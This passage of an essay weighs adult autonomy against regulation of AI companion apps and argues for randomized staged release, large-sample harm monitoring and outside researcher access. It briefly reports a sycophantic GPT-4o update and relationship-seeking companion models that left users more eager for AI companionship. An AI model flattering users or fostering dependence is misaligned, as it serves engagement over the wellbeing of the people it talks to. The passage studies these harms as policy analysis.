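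The argument for adult autonomy is that people know their own lives better than a regulator does. On this view, a widow who enjoys her nightly chats with an AI companion shouldn't have to prove that they improve her score on a loneliness questionnaire. The FTC and the FDA both give this view some weight. The FTC does not aim to second-guess particular purchases, and the FDA accepts that some reasonable patients will take a high risk for a benefit they value.

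This argument is weaker if the product changes what people want, as relationship-seeking models did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People in that trial who felt sadder when their conversations ended were also more eager to seek AI companionship again. But good friendships change people's wants too, so the change doesn't by itself show a loss of control. Offering heavy users a free tool that blocks the app at night would provide better evidence. If many switched it on, or tried to cut down and failed, a defender of autonomy should accept limits that help people do what they already want. If hardly anyone wanted the tool, restrictions on adults would be harder to defend.

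Staged release is a compromise in which a company gives a feature to a small group, checks for harm, and expands access only if the results are good. Choosing the first users at random would provide a comparison group with almost no extra work. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it measured what users preferred and how often they came back, not whether they were better off.

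Detecting rare harms requires very large groups of users. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users have a mental health crisis in a given month without a new feature, and 12 do with it. A company would need about 430,000 people in each of the two groups, one with the feature and one without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but most companion apps don't, so they would have to pool their data or accept that they can detect only larger or more common harms.

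A company that monitors its own product also has a reason not to look too hard for harm, so outside researchers should have access to the results. Companies update their models often, and good results for one model may not apply to its replacement. McGuireWoods expects that courts may require companies to keep adding warnings and safety features after release as evidence of harm accumulates, because software can be updated. The case for staged release would weaken if outsiders kept finding harms that company monitoring had missed. It would also weaken if dependence usually took years to appear, because a feature tested for three months would by then have reached everyone.
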